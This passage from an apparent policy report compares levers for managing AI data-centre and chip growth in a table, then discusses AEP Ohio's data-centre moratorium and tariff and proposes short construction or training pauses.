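| Private power | Years, because turbines are scarce | Developers | Pollution and plant failures |
| Purchase cap | Months, if it overrides contracts | Data centres | Resale and shell buyers |
| Purchase tax | Months | Data centres and chipmakers | Buyers hide untaxed chips |
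| Electronics credit | Within about a year | Taxpayers | False claims |
| Factory tax credit | 2028 or later | Taxpayers | Companies claim it for factories they would have built anyway |
| Chinese memory | Months, if makers have chips to sell | Rival makers; the public bears the security risk | Tracking where the chips go |
| Training and release rules | Months after inspectors get access | AI developers and their customers | Secret work and unreliable tests |

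### Using a short moratorium to prepare

AEP Ohio's tariff followed a moratorium on new data-centre agreements in central Ohio, which the utility began in March 2023 and the state regulator ordered it to lift 28 months later, when approving the tariff (PUCO (2025)). The utility didn't apply for the tariff until May 2024. The regulator then spent almost 14 months on the case, in which AEP Ohio and the technology companies backed rival settlements.

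The pause helped because contracts signed before the tariff keep the older 60% minimum. Without the pause, developers in central Ohio could have rushed to sign while the regulator was still considering the new terms.

Another state could move faster by copying an existing tariff. It might pause large connections for a year, have its utility apply for the tariff in the first month, and end the pause when the new terms take effect. The pause would need a fixed end date in case the regulator was late. Counties could use the same year to set noise and water limits. Emergency power cuts also fit this approach, because the switches are cheaper to install before a site opens.

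A construction pause adds little to a memory tax, a tax credit or a new chip factory, because none of them depends on stopping construction. For AI safety, a short pause on training the most capable models would be more useful than a construction pause, because it would give inspectors time to set up tests before companies train stronger systems on hardware they already own.
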